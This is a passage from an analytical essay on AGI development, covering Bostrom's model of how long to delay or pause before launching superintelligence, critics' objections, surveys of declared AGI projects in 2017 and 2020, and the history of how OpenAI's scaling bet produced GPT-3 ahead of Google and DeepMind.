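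About as many people die during a year's delay before AGI as during a year's delay after it, but the later delay improves safety far more. Bostrom therefore recommends reaching AGI quickly and then being ready to pause before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In the five-year scenario, with a starting risk of 20%, the best pause is about nine months if the developer cannot change when AGI arrives. If the developer could have AGI today, the best plan would be to take it, pause for 1.3 years and then launch.

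The plan depends on the pause happening. Hurrying to AGI and then pausing for 1.3 years lowers the risk from 20% to about 10.5%. Hurrying and then launching immediately leaves it at 20%, which is worse than the 15.5% from five years of ordinary safety work and no pause. The rapid gains after AGI arrives are also an assumption, which the paper supports with plausible reasons but no measurements.

Bostrom would prefer the leading developer to pause by using up its own lead, since that needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates the current lead at a few months, which may be too short for the pause he recommends. A government could impose a longer pause, but work might then move to less scrupulous countries or to the military, a temporary ban might become permanent, or progress in chips and algorithms might make the eventual jump in capabilities more sudden. Some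 LessWrong readers objected that several of these risks are ways a pause could fail rather than drawbacks of a successful one.

Safety tests could help a developer decide how long to pause. In a version of the model where nobody knows the initial risk, the developer launches early if the system keeps passing tests and waits if it keeps failing. With AGI five years away and safety improving by 10% a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, tests justify launching sooner, shortening the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raising the risk. Tests are useful only if the developer is willing to act on a bad result.

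### If future people count

By contrast, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), as Bostrom now summarises it, showed that even very long delays can be best on an impersonal view if they lower the risk of extinction, because the future at stake is so long. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would use up 1% of that time, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify waiting about ten million years. The 170,000 deaths a day are still a loss on this view, but a tiny one compared with the loss of everyone who could ever live.

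Waiting can still be dangerous, because something else might destroy civilisation first. A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, compares that danger with the risk from AI. The waiting rule is nearly the same, but *h*, the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, replaces the ordinary death rate. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the AI risk falls by more than *h*(1 − *P*) a year. If *h* were 0.1%, an invented figure, a developer facing a 20% risk should wait as long as that risk falls by more than 0.08 percentage points a year, instead of 1.9. Yudkowsky's haste in 2000 makes sense in these terms, because he expected a ruinous war before 2015, which implies a very large *h*.

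### The objections

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk and counts Bostrom among his main influences, responded in *Full speed ahead!* that he found the case for acceleration abhorrent. He objects that Bostrom left the interests of future people to later work, which may come too late. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing which premise to publish first, even if Bostrom can say he was only following it to its conclusion. On LessWrong, the user habryka called the premise "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for public decisions, and pointed out that it would have required earlier generations to gamble humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality.

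Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He examined it because it may be one part of a more plausible view. He also thought that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but said this is very different from not caring about extinction.

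Habryka is right about the difference, and even a little concern for the future changes the result. The reader who reprogrammed the model assumed people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, they would then wait about 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would drop from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6%. Life expectancy changes slowly around the launch date that maximizes it, so a long delay shortens existing people's lives relatively little. It is less certain that people would accept even that loss. Another reader cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the plainest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

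Consent is a harder problem for the surgery analogy, because a patient chooses an operation and bears the risk, whereas a company that launches superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone else too. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom came closest to answering this objection in a reply to Jan Kulveit, a LessWrong commenter who complained that the analysis ignored the patient's wishes. Bostrom said that a patient who makes the final decision can still use an analysis of the trade-offs, and that one can study the consequences without settling who ought to decide. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't show that a developer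 may act on the result.

The average also doesn't show who gains. One reader asked what would happen if only about 3,000 billionaires got the 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the break-even risk would fall from 97% to roughly one in 80,000. Another reader observed that the simple model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as certainly killing 97% of people so that the rest can live longer. Bostrom replied to the second reader that the simple model leaves out distribution, and that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance even if the numbers match. The paper leaves which people or countries would benefit most outside its scope. This omission also weakens his argument that the poor should want an early launch, which holds only if the poor share in the benefits.

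Finally, several readers questioned the assumption that success would bring very long lives and that nothing else could. An AI that obeyed its owners might leave everybody else in permanent servitude, which some readers considered worse than death. Bostrom conceded that he had chosen the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. His paper does allow for anti-ageing treatments developed without AGI, which in some cases would justify waiting decades longer, but readers complained that he never estimates how likely such treatments are. He replied that progress in longevity medicine had been slow, but agreed that such treatments would be a good way to make a later launch better for existing people. Cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, would also help, though very few people sign up for it.

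### The same wish, different dates

The table gives the best delay for a risk that starts at 20%, under Bostrom's basic model and several variations of it. The figures in the first three rows come from the paper. The other delays, except the 11 years in the row on future generations, are new calculations with the same formulas.

| Assumption | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
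| Basic model | 8 months | none |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | none |
| 3% discount rate, later life twice as good | none | none |
| Success gives 60 years instead of 1,400 | 11 years | none |
| Death rate of 0.75% a year instead of 2.5% | 11 years | none |
| People give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations | 11 years | 5 years |
| Only extinction counts, with a 0.1% yearly chance from other causes | 29 years | 79 years |

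Two developers could both sincerely want fewer people to die, yet one could decide to launch this year and the other to wait for decades. They might disagree about whether unborn people count, or only about how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Wanting fewer deaths does rule out some choices, such as launching when the risk is high and another year's work would cut it sharply. But within a wide range, the choice depends on the developer's own estimates, which are open to the kind of bias that Shulman warned about. Häggström fears this bias in Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has his own reasons for urgency.

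## The surveys of projects that declared AGI as their goal

Bostrom's calculation concerns a developer that is about to have superintelligence, but most groups that have set out to build AGI never came close. If declaring the goal made success much more likely, the motives of the people who declare it would strongly affect who builds AGI first. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that most of these people did not understand the problem. Surveys from 2017 and 2020 list enough projects to check what became of the people who declared the goal.

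### Who declares the goal

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Above-Average AI Scientists*, recalls having lunch at an early AGI conference with the head of a funded AGI project at a major corporation. The man had better academic credentials than Yudkowsky, many more years of experience and plenty of computing power, but he was a creationist. Yudkowsky thought that anybody who understood minds well enough to build one would know how evolution had produced them, and concluded that starting an AGI project required no test of competence.

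Yudkowsky attributed this to a selection effect. In the early days of AI, someone as able as John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, would attempt general intelligence because nobody knew how hard it was. By 2008 the most able researchers knew how hard it was, and Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, had made a successful career in ordinary AI instead. That left AGI mostly to people who underestimated the difficulty. Yudkowsky rated the typical attendee of an AGI conference as more able than the typical attendee of a mainstream AI conference, but much less able than the leading mainstream researchers. He allowed for exceptions such as Steve Omohundro, who later became chief scientist of the company AIBrain.

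Yudkowsky therefore saw no reason to panic whenever another project promised general intelligence within five years. But he thought the researchers could succeed as a community by sharing partial successes and accumulating tricks, much as natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding it. He also thought a breakthrough might bring people of Norvig's ability back into the field, in which case the AGI researchers of 2008 would be a poor guide to later ones.

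Goertzel objected in the comments that Yudkowsky might be giving high marks to people who thought as he did, when nobody knew which kind of ability AGI required. This is a good objection to judging strangers' ability over lunch, but the selection effect does not depend on those judgments. When well-informed people think a problem is hopeless, many of those who announce that they will solve it are likely to be badly informed. A few may be able people who know the odds and try anyway because they care so much about the result. Idealism could therefore affect who enters an unpromising field more than it affects who enters a profitable one.

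A commenter called James made the rival forecast that AGI would come from "small continuous improvements in services such as Google search". A search engine that kept getting better at understanding requests might eventually pass a Turing test, and Google would not need a theory of safe self-improvement to keep improving it. Of the readers who doubted this, one thought Google's approach had nothing to do with AGI, and another thought the company was making a show of not trying. If James was right, surveys of declared AGI projects would miss the developers who would eventually build it.

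### The 45 projects of 2017 and the 72 of 2020

Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, tried to list every active AGI project. Baum directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the think tank that published the survey. He searched eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, earlier technical surveys and the web, and found 45 projects in 30 countries. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 72 projects in 37 countries.

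Most of the increase came from better searching. Fitzgerald and colleagues applied the new methods to 2017 and found that at least 70 projects had been active then. Of those, 57 were still active in 2020. Only 15 new projects had started since 2017.

The surveys' rules for inclusion matter for any later comparison. The surveys counted a project as active if it had shown any public activity in the previous three years, even a blog post, and even if it had since closed. They included some projects that didn't call themselves AGI projects but whose work was judged capable of leading to AGI. They left out groups that worked only on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, unless those groups explicitly said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to examine one by one and experts disagreed about whether the method could lead to AGI.

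Of the 72 projects, 32 had their headquarters in the United States, five in China and four in Britain. Companies ran 45 of them, at least in part, and universities ran 15. Fifty-three had roughly 15 full-time staff or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. Only four had about 50 or more: DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project.

The table gives the number of projects that stated each goal. Some stated several. The figures for 2017 use the stricter rules of 2020.

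| Stated goal | The 45 projects found in 2017 | All 70 now known from 2017 | The 72 projects of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to humanity | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Knowledge, or the intellectual achievement itself | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Benefit to enhanced humans or machines (transhumanist) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Profit | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Benefit to ecosystems | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Benefit to animals | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| None that the authors could identify | 10 | 17 | 18 |

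The row for transhumanism probably understates its influence, because a founder who wanted AGI to cure disease would count as humanitarian, even though curing disease is one of the most common transhumanist hopes. The classification also depended heavily on wording. Prome, a small American company, counted as humanitarian because its founder had written "we want to push humanity forward."

### What the stated goals are worth

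Only three of the 45 company projects stated profit as a goal. Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that many more probably sought profit, since they counted only explicit statements and several companies were plainly trying to sell AGI as a product. The categories could be hard to tell apart. Curious AI, a Finnish company, counted as seeking profit because it promised customers savings and new business opportunities. Graphen advertised "enterprise-ready" products but counted as humanitarian because it said it wanted to make an impact in real life.

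Some companies rejected profit as their aim. GoodAI, a Czech company, said that building AGI was neither a race nor about making money, but also that it wanted to build AGI "as fast as possible" to help humanity and understand the universe. If GoodAI meant both statements, it was hurrying because of idealism rather than competition.

The authors were just as cautious about the rest of their data, since they had searched only public sources and only in English. Six projects active in 2017 had not been publicly visible at the time, so the authors supposed that about six were hidden in 2020. They also warned that a project might appear responsible in public while recklessly pursuing its own interests.

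On safety, 18 of the 72 projects counted as active, 12 acknowledged the issue without working on it, four dismissed it and 38 had no position that the authors could find. Baum had reported in 2017 that companies tended to state humanitarian goals and were likelier to work on safety, while universities tended to state intellectual goals and did less. The goals still divided that way in 2020, with 26 of the 45 company projects stating humanitarian goals and 12 of the 15 academic projects stating intellectual ones. The link with safety was much weaker:

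| Type of project in 2020 | Active on safety, or at least acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Purely humanitarian goals | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Purely intellectual goals | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Based only at companies | 19 of 42 (45%) |
| Based only at universities | 5 of 13 (38%) |

If two more of the intellectual projects had mentioned safety, the gap between the first two rows would have closed, and one more academic project doing so would have closed the gap between companies and universities. The standard for being "active" was also low. The company Cognitive Science & Solutions met it by describing its AI as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable. DeepMind received the same grade for researching long-term safety with OpenAI. These figures are therefore weak evidence that developers with humanitarian goals take more care.

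Fitzgerald and colleagues nevertheless drew some hope from the surveys. They thought that the modest agreement on humanitarian goals, especially among the larger projects, might reduce the desire to compete, and that shared staff and joint research suggested a community working towards a common end. DeepMind and OpenAI were the best example, with the same stated goal, the same grade for safety and a record of working together, but they still became direct commercial rivals.

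### Which projects reached the frontier

In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.AI and Google. The order changes from month to month, but these seven are a reasonable sample of the developers with the most capable public models.

| Developer | On the survey lists? | Connection |
|---|---|---|
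| OpenAI | Yes, in 2017 and 2020 | The same organisation |
| Google | Yes, in 2017 and 2020 | Through DeepMind, which it owned; it merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023 |
| Meta | In part, in 2017 and 2020 | The lists include CommAI, a different project at the same company |
| Anthropic | No | Founded in 2021, by former OpenAI staff |
| SpaceXAI | No | Its predecessor xAI dates from 2023; Elon Musk, who founded it, had co-founded OpenAI |
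| Moonshot | No | Founded in 2023 |
| Z.AI | No | Founded in 2019 |

So two of the seven were on the lists, or three if Meta counts. Of the four that were missing, three did not exist yet. The fourth, Z.AI, did, but the search was in English and left out most deep learning, so it could have missed Z.AI either because the company is Chinese or because it works on deep learning. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) published a ranking of openly downloadable models that adds DeepSeek, MiniMax and Xiaomi, which makes the MiMo models. None of these three was on the lists.

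The survey also considered Google Brain but left it out because it classed its work as mainly narrow AI. Google's present models therefore come from a merger between DeepMind, which declared AGI as its goal, and a group that the survey did not count as an AGI project.

Most of the listed projects did not come close to the frontier. Twelve of the 45 projects from 2017 were inactive by 2020. They included several university projects whose leaders had retired or moved to other work, and Maluuba, a Canadian company that Microsoft bought and dissolved. Uber's AI laboratory closed in 2020 but still counted as active that year under the three-year rule. The Human Brain Project, one of the four largest, had funding for ten years from 2013 and has since ended.

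Only two of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey are now at the frontier independently, and both were among the four largest. Declaring AGI as a goal was not enough to get there. Size was a much better guide, but it was not sufficient either, since the two brain-simulation projects were also large and did not reach the frontier.

This fits Yudkowsky's low opinion of the typical AGI project, but it does not support his lack of concern about individual projects, because the danger depends on the most successful developers, not the typical one. Legg came from the small AGI community that Yudkowsky was describing, and two years later he co-founded DeepMind. Yudkowsky's two qualifications have held up better than his main argument. Researchers did build on one another's partial successes, and after deep learning began to work, very able people joined companies that wanted to build AGI.

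James was partly right too. Google is among the leaders, and much of the method behind today's systems, training ever larger language models, came out of ordinary AI research. But laboratories, most of which had AGI or something like it in mind, built the leading systems as new products rather than by gradually improving a search engine.

### Did declaring the goal help?

A fair test would compare groups that declared the goal with similar groups that did not. The surveys have no such comparison group because they leave out nearly all of deep learning. The closest available comparison is between large companies. Six publicly traded companies had a project on the 2020 list: Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu, Tencent and Uber. A careful search found no AGI project at seven others: Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter. Of the six with a project, Google and Facebook (now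 Meta) are among the seven leading developers of September 2026. None of the companies without one is, unless one counts Twitter, which later became part of xAI.

Declaring companies did better, but there were only two successes. If these had been spread at random among the 13 companies, both would have gone to declaring companies about 19% of the time. The comparison also counts Meta's declared project, CommAI, as a success, although Meta's current models did not come from it.

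It is not always clear who has declared AGI as their goal. Anthropic's Amodei dislikes the term and talks about "powerful AI" instead, so a search for "AGI" might miss his company, which ranked first. The interactive edition of Keep the Future Human notes that many people would regard the two as equivalent, but that he has not explicitly said he wants to build it. Aguirre nevertheless includes Anthropic's founders among those who specifically aimed at AGI.

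Even a large difference between the two groups would not show that the goal itself caused the success, because declaring the goal can attract money. Google paid $650 million for DeepMind in 2014, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, has said that the agreement included continuing to pursue general AI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 explicitly to develop AGI. In both cases the goal may have helped by persuading a rich company to pay for computers and staff, whatever the founders' reasons for choosing it.

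The prospect of money also leads some projects to declare AGI as their goal. Besides the 72 projects, Fitzgerald and colleagues found 39 that advertised a focus on AGI or something close to it but showed little or no sign of working on it. They suspected that some were using the term to draw attention. Projects have far more to gain from the term now. PitchBook's *2024 Emerging Space Brief AGI Research* (2024) gives yearly totals for venture capital deals in AGI research between 2018 and 2024 that range from tens of millions of dollars to more than $16 billion. A new survey of stated goals would therefore probably be weaker evidence of motives than the old ones were.

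## Language models: who found the method and who bet on it

The surveys of declared projects left out nearly all of deep learning, the field that produced today's leading systems. The history of those systems is a better test of whether people who pursue AGI are more likely to produce it than programmers with more ordinary aims. People working on other problems supplied most of the components. OpenAI, which had wanted AGI since its founding in 2015, was the first to bet heavily on building very large models from them. Without OpenAI, models like its GPT-3 would probably have come six months to a year later, and without any of the groups that wanted AGI, perhaps two years later.

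### Games, photographs and translation

Nvidia developed its graphics chips for video games. Drawing a scene means doing the same simple arithmetic on many pixels at once, and training a neural network takes similar arithmetic, so researchers could use the same chips. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a network on two gaming cards and entered it in ImageNet, a contest to identify objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the best rival. Their paper was about recognising images, but someone on the team may still have been thinking about AGI, since Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI.

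The transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, came from a Google team that wanted better translation. Earlier translation networks had to process a sentence one word after another. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, relied on "attention" instead. The network compares each word with all the others, and the comparisons determine how much each one contributes to the updated numbers that represent the word. The comparisons can run at the same time, which suits graphics chips. After three and a half days of training on eight Nvidia chips, the network set a new single-model record for translating English into French. Noam Shazeer talked in The Batch's *AI Transformed* about the transformer's uses at Google for translation, search and accessibility.

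In June 2018 OpenAI trained the first GPT, using the transformer developed by Google researchers working on translation. GPT learned to predict the next word in a large body of text, and only afterwards was trained on particular tasks. Four months later, other Google researchers built on OpenAI's work with BERT, which also learned from raw text. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) contrasted their design with OpenAI's and reported records on eleven language tasks, including question answering. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), BERT's success set off a "gold rush" of ever larger language models.

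A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The sizes in this table come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3.

| Date | Developer and model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | OpenAI, GPT | 0.1 billion |
| October 2018 | Google, BERT | 0.3 billion |
| February 2019 | OpenAI, GPT-2 | 1.5 billion |
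| September 2019 | Nvidia, Megatron | 8 billion |
| October 2019 | Google, T5 | 11 billion |
| February 2020 | Microsoft, Turing-NLG | 17 billion |
| May 2020 | OpenAI, GPT-3 | 175 billion |

Nvidia, Google and Microsoft each held the record for the largest language model before OpenAI built GPT-3, which was ten times larger than any of theirs. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues gave mostly practical reasons for the work, such as avoiding the need to collect thousands of labelled examples for every new task. A reader who did not know that OpenAI aimed to build AGI could have taken the paper for ordinary language research.

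### What a scaling law says

A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Its loss is a measure of error, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came. A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as developers use larger models, more text or more computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as

*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *AC*^(−*α*)

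where *C* is the amount of computation (or of data, or the size of the model), *L*∞ is a floor that the loss never goes below, and *A* and *α* are constants that researchers fit to experiments.

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and saw no sign of the loss reaching a floor. They found that the loss was proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the computation budget, if the model was the best size for that budget. Ten times the computation therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computation.

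A loss of 3 means that the model typically gives the right word a probability of about 5%, and ten times the computation raises that only to about 7%. The writer Gwern argues in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay on GPT-3, that the last small gains are the most valuable. A model learns spelling and common phrases early, and its remaining errors are about harder things, such as whether a person in a story is still alive or what happens to ice cream in a freezer. Always choosing the right pronoun for that person, instead of guessing, improves the average prediction by less than 0.02 bits per character of text, but any reader would notice the difference.

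The law mattered because large training runs were expensive. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study by Ben Cottier, estimates the computing cost of GPT-3's final training run at about $12 million, and the whole project's at about $49 million. Without a scaling law, a developer might have paid that much for a model hardly better than one a hundredth of its size. With the law, the developer could train small models cheaply and use their results to predict the large model's loss before paying for it.

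It was still a gamble, because nobody knew whether a lower loss would make the model much more useful. Let *p* be the chance that it would, *V* the value of success and *K* the cost. The run is worth making if

*pV* > *K*

Suppose a project costs $50 million. A company that hopes for a $200 million product needs a 25% chance of success to justify the expense, while somebody who would pay $5 billion for a real step towards AGI needs only 1%. Believing in the scaling law raises *p*, the estimated chance of success, and wanting AGI raises *V*, the value placed on success. The two motives are easy to confuse because OpenAI's leaders had both.

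The scaling law was less secure than a law of physics. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local empirical model, since its slope can change from one range to another. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that two of their formulas would contradict each other at about three times the computation GPT-3 later used, give or take a factor of ten, so the trend had to break by that point. They also put too much weight on model size. DeepMind later found that smaller models trained on more text could do as well with about a third of the computation.

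Other researchers found such a law before OpenAI did. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) traces the work back to Cortes and colleagues in 1993 and Hestness and colleagues in 2017. The 2017 team worked at Baidu, the Chinese search company, so Baidu had evidence for scaling three years before GPT-3 but did not act on it as OpenAI did.

GPT-3's loss roughly matched the trend. The model could also learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, which the formula had not predicted. It answered 71% of one set of trivia questions correctly, beating specially trained models that also could not look anything up. Gwern, who had expected the gains to be shrinking by 100 billion parameters, knew of nobody who had predicted the result in numbers.

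### Wanting AGI was not enough

DeepMind had wanted AGI for longer than OpenAI and had Google's money, but its head, Demis Hassabis, doubted that language models would lead to it. Mallaby reports in *The Infinity Machine* (2026) that DeepMind's original business plan called it a mistake to think "that language is intelligence expressed". Hassabis thought a system could read all of Wikipedia without understanding that a dropped glass will smash, because it had never acted in the world. He also thought human behaviour was far too varied for internet text to cover most of it.

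Hassabis now says that he misjudged both points. The people who test the models pass on some of their experience of the world through their feedback, and about fourteen trillion words turned out to cover most of what people do. His doubts were reasonable at the time, because DeepMind had had its greatest successes with systems that learned by acting in games. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), a digest of Kevin Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles*, contrasts Hassabis's scepticism about scaling laws with Altman's "unshakable belief in limitless scaling". The two men shared a goal, but their different technical forecasts determined which of their organisations built GPT-3.

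The older AGI community did worse. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007, still updated), an overview of the field, describes several of its designs. Cyc's developers set out to enter at least a million common-sense facts. ACT-R is a model of human thought based on psychology experiments, Hierarchical Temporal Memory imitates the brain's cortex, and AIXI is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run. None led to a system that competes with the leading language models. Most had little money, so this is not a fair test of the ideas, but it does show that aiming for AGI achieved little by itself.

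Thinking hard about AGI did not lead people to the method either. In a 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky could not recall making any particular predictions in 2008–2015 about what AI could do before AGI. He credited Dario Amodei, who worked on the scaling laws and GPT-3 at OpenAI, with something like an advance prediction of GPT-3.

OpenAI turned to language models after starting with other projects. Among the best known were a team of programs that played the video game Dota 2 and a robot hand that learned to handle objects. Neither became the basis of its later products, and OpenAI closed its robotics team. But it later used PPO, a learning algorithm from that period, to train its chatbots, and Gwern counts both projects among the early signs that larger training runs bring better behaviour. The goal of AGI gave OpenAI a reason to keep trying methods, but the company still had to find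 out which one would work.

In an interview that Gwern quotes, Sutskever said that once researchers had the data and the computers, the missing piece was "conviction". But Cyc's developers had conviction for decades. When dozens of teams are each sure of a different route, one may be right partly by luck, and its founders will later look far-sighted.

### Google had the method and the computers

Google had not made a company-wide bet on AGI, but it had invented the transformer and was willing to pay for large training runs. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of Cottier's study, compares the computation used to train different models with the trend at the time. The biggest outlier is Google's 2016 translation system, at about 350 times the trend. In January 2020 Google described Meena, a chatbot trained with about a third as much computation as GPT-3. Meena was roughly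 ten times above the trend, about as far as GPT-3 was four months later.

Cottier thinks OpenAI's willingness to spend was probably the key to its lead over Google. The figures for Meena and the translation system make it doubtful that Google was unwilling to spend in general. Google was willing to spend heavily on a system with a use it already understood, but was slower to spend on a very large general model whose uses were still unclear.

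Some people at Google saw the commercial danger. In a 2018 internal email, which Willison (2024) reproduces, Eric Lehman warned that a powerful language system might come from Microsoft, Baidu "or even a startup". His reasoning didn't depend on a theory of AGI. Google's search engine had an advantage because it could learn from the behaviour of so many users, and BERT suggested that a competitor could replace much of that feedback with raw text.

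Google nevertheless kept Meena from the public, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before Google had released a comparable chatbot. Advisor Perspectives' *AI Superstars That Google Lost* (2023) attributes this to Google's size, citing an estimate that 7,133 of its roughly 140,000 staff worked on AI. By July 2023, the last of the transformer's eight inventors still at Google was leaving.

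### How many months the believers gained

One way to estimate OpenAI's lead is to extrapolate from the largest models other developers had built. Between October 2018 and February 2020, the largest model from Google, Nvidia or Microsoft grew from 0.3 billion parameters to 17 billion, a factor of 57 in 16 months. At that rate they would have matched GPT-3's 175 billion in November 2020, six months after it appeared. But they already had OpenAI's example to follow during those 16 months, and Nvidia had based its model closely on GPT-2. They did not keep up that pace either. More than three months after GPT-3, Gwern could find no new model of the same type that was even as large as Microsoft's.

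The actual gaps were longer. The months in this table run to the end of training where Cottier could estimate that date, and otherwise to the announcement.

| Developer and model | Months after GPT-3 | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, Gopher | 7 | Better |
| Naver, HyperClova | 12 | Possibly as good |
| AI21 Labs, Jurassic-1-Jumbo | about 12 | Similar |
| Google, PaLM | about 18 | Much better |
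| Meta, OPT-175B | 23 | About as good |

Only DeepMind had AGI as its mission. Naver is a South Korean internet company, and AI21 Labs is an Israeli language-technology startup. Developers without an AGI mission therefore needed 12 to 23 months to produce a comparable model.

DeepMind and Google would have needed longer if they had not seen GPT-3. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Gwern quotes, wrote of the atomic bomb that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it. Cottier guesses that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google by about six months, with a 90% range of one to 18. By that estimate, DeepMind would have taken about 13 months without it instead of 7, and Google about 24 instead of 18. If GPT-3 sped up Naver by the same amount, Naver would have needed 18 months without it.

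Rethink Priorities gives a shorter figure for OpenAI's own effect. Had OpenAI published neither paper, Cottier thinks another developer would have found the scaling laws or built a model as capable as GPT-3 within about six months, again with a range of one to 18. This allows for a rival that found the laws before it could train the model. Cottier also estimates that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than experts would have expected. That is a weighted average of three guesses:

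- The average growth in training computation pointed to June 2022, or 25 months after GPT-3 (weight 30%).
- Allowing for the fact that the largest projects run well above the average gave a delay of two months (weight 50%).
- A researcher at an AI safety laboratory thought GPT-3 had moved other developers forward by about a year (weight 20%).

The weighted sum is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or 10.9 months. Other weights could have given a very different result, so "about a year" is as precise as the evidence allows.

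AGI itself may not arrive a year or two sooner as a result. Later progress depends on chips, electricity and money, and developers who start late can copy what works, so an early lead may shrink. But ChatGPT's success brought in investment that might otherwise have come later. If AGI did arrive a full year sooner, and safety researchers would have used that year to cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 18%, the hurry would have added two percentage points to the risk. The added risk would be smaller if safety researchers needed large language models to study. In one case, a concern for safety helped to speed up the technology. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that DeepMind began scaling up language models soon afterwards to use them in alignment research.

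Concern about AGI also slowed OpenAI a little. The company held back the GPT-3 paper, for about four months by Cottier's estimate, and a staff member gave worries about AGI as one reason. In an interview that Cottier cites, the same person said, "But it's months, it doesn't really count," and described the strain of waiting while a rival might publish first.

### Belief, computing power or freedom

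OpenAI's lead could have come from its belief in AGI, its access to computers or its freedom to take risks. The other groups differed from OpenAI in ways that help separate these explanations.

| Group | Wanted AGI | Expected scaling to work before GPT-3 | Could pay for the computers | Comparable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | First |
| DeepMind | Yes | Its head doubted it | Yes | After 7 months |
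| Google's other AI teams | Not as their stated goal | Not strongly | Yes | After about 18 months |
| Older AGI projects | Yes | Mostly no | Mostly no | None |

Building a model like GPT-3 required a lot of computing power. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, set out to copy GPT-3 and had no managers or shareholders to stop it. Even with donated computers, its largest model by February 2022 had 20 billion parameters and was weaker than GPT-3. But computing power can't explain why OpenAI beat Google and DeepMind, since both could afford to train such a model. Rethink Priorities concludes that Google and DeepMind had not realized how useful and predictable scaling up language models would be.

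Belief in scaling fits the order of the first models better than belief in AGI does, because DeepMind believed in AGI and was still late. Belief in scaling also seems to have spread as people changed employers, since DeepMind's effort began soon after Irving arrived from OpenAI. After GPT-3 showed that the method worked, the first companies without an AGI mission followed within about a year. Wanting AGI probably mattered most before GPT-3, when it could make a doubtful $49 million project look worthwhile. The evidence for this is weak, though, because only one group was first.

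Freedom to take risks better explains what happened later. By 2021 Google had another conversational model, LaMDA, as well as the computers and the proof that scaling worked, but OpenAI released a chatbot first. Google had a search business and a reputation to protect, so it had more to lose than a smaller company if its chatbot gave false or offensive answers.

Google's internal records from 2018 to 2020 could settle much of this. If nobody there proposed a training run on the scale of GPT-3, the company lacked the belief to try one. If someone did and managers refused because it served no product or might embarrass them, the company lacked the freedom to try. If managers approved it but gave the chips to other teams, computing power was the limit after all. OpenAI's budget discussions would be just as useful, because they might show whether its leaders approved GPT-3 because they wanted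 AGI or because the scaling law made it look like a good investment. A company with no interest in AGI could have made the same investment for the second reason.

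## DeepMind: a safety plan that depended on being first

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Legg already thought AI might cause a catastrophe. The founders hoped to get so far ahead of everyone else that they could slow down as they neared AGI and make it safe. This plan gave people who feared AGI a reason to build it quickly.

### What the founders wanted

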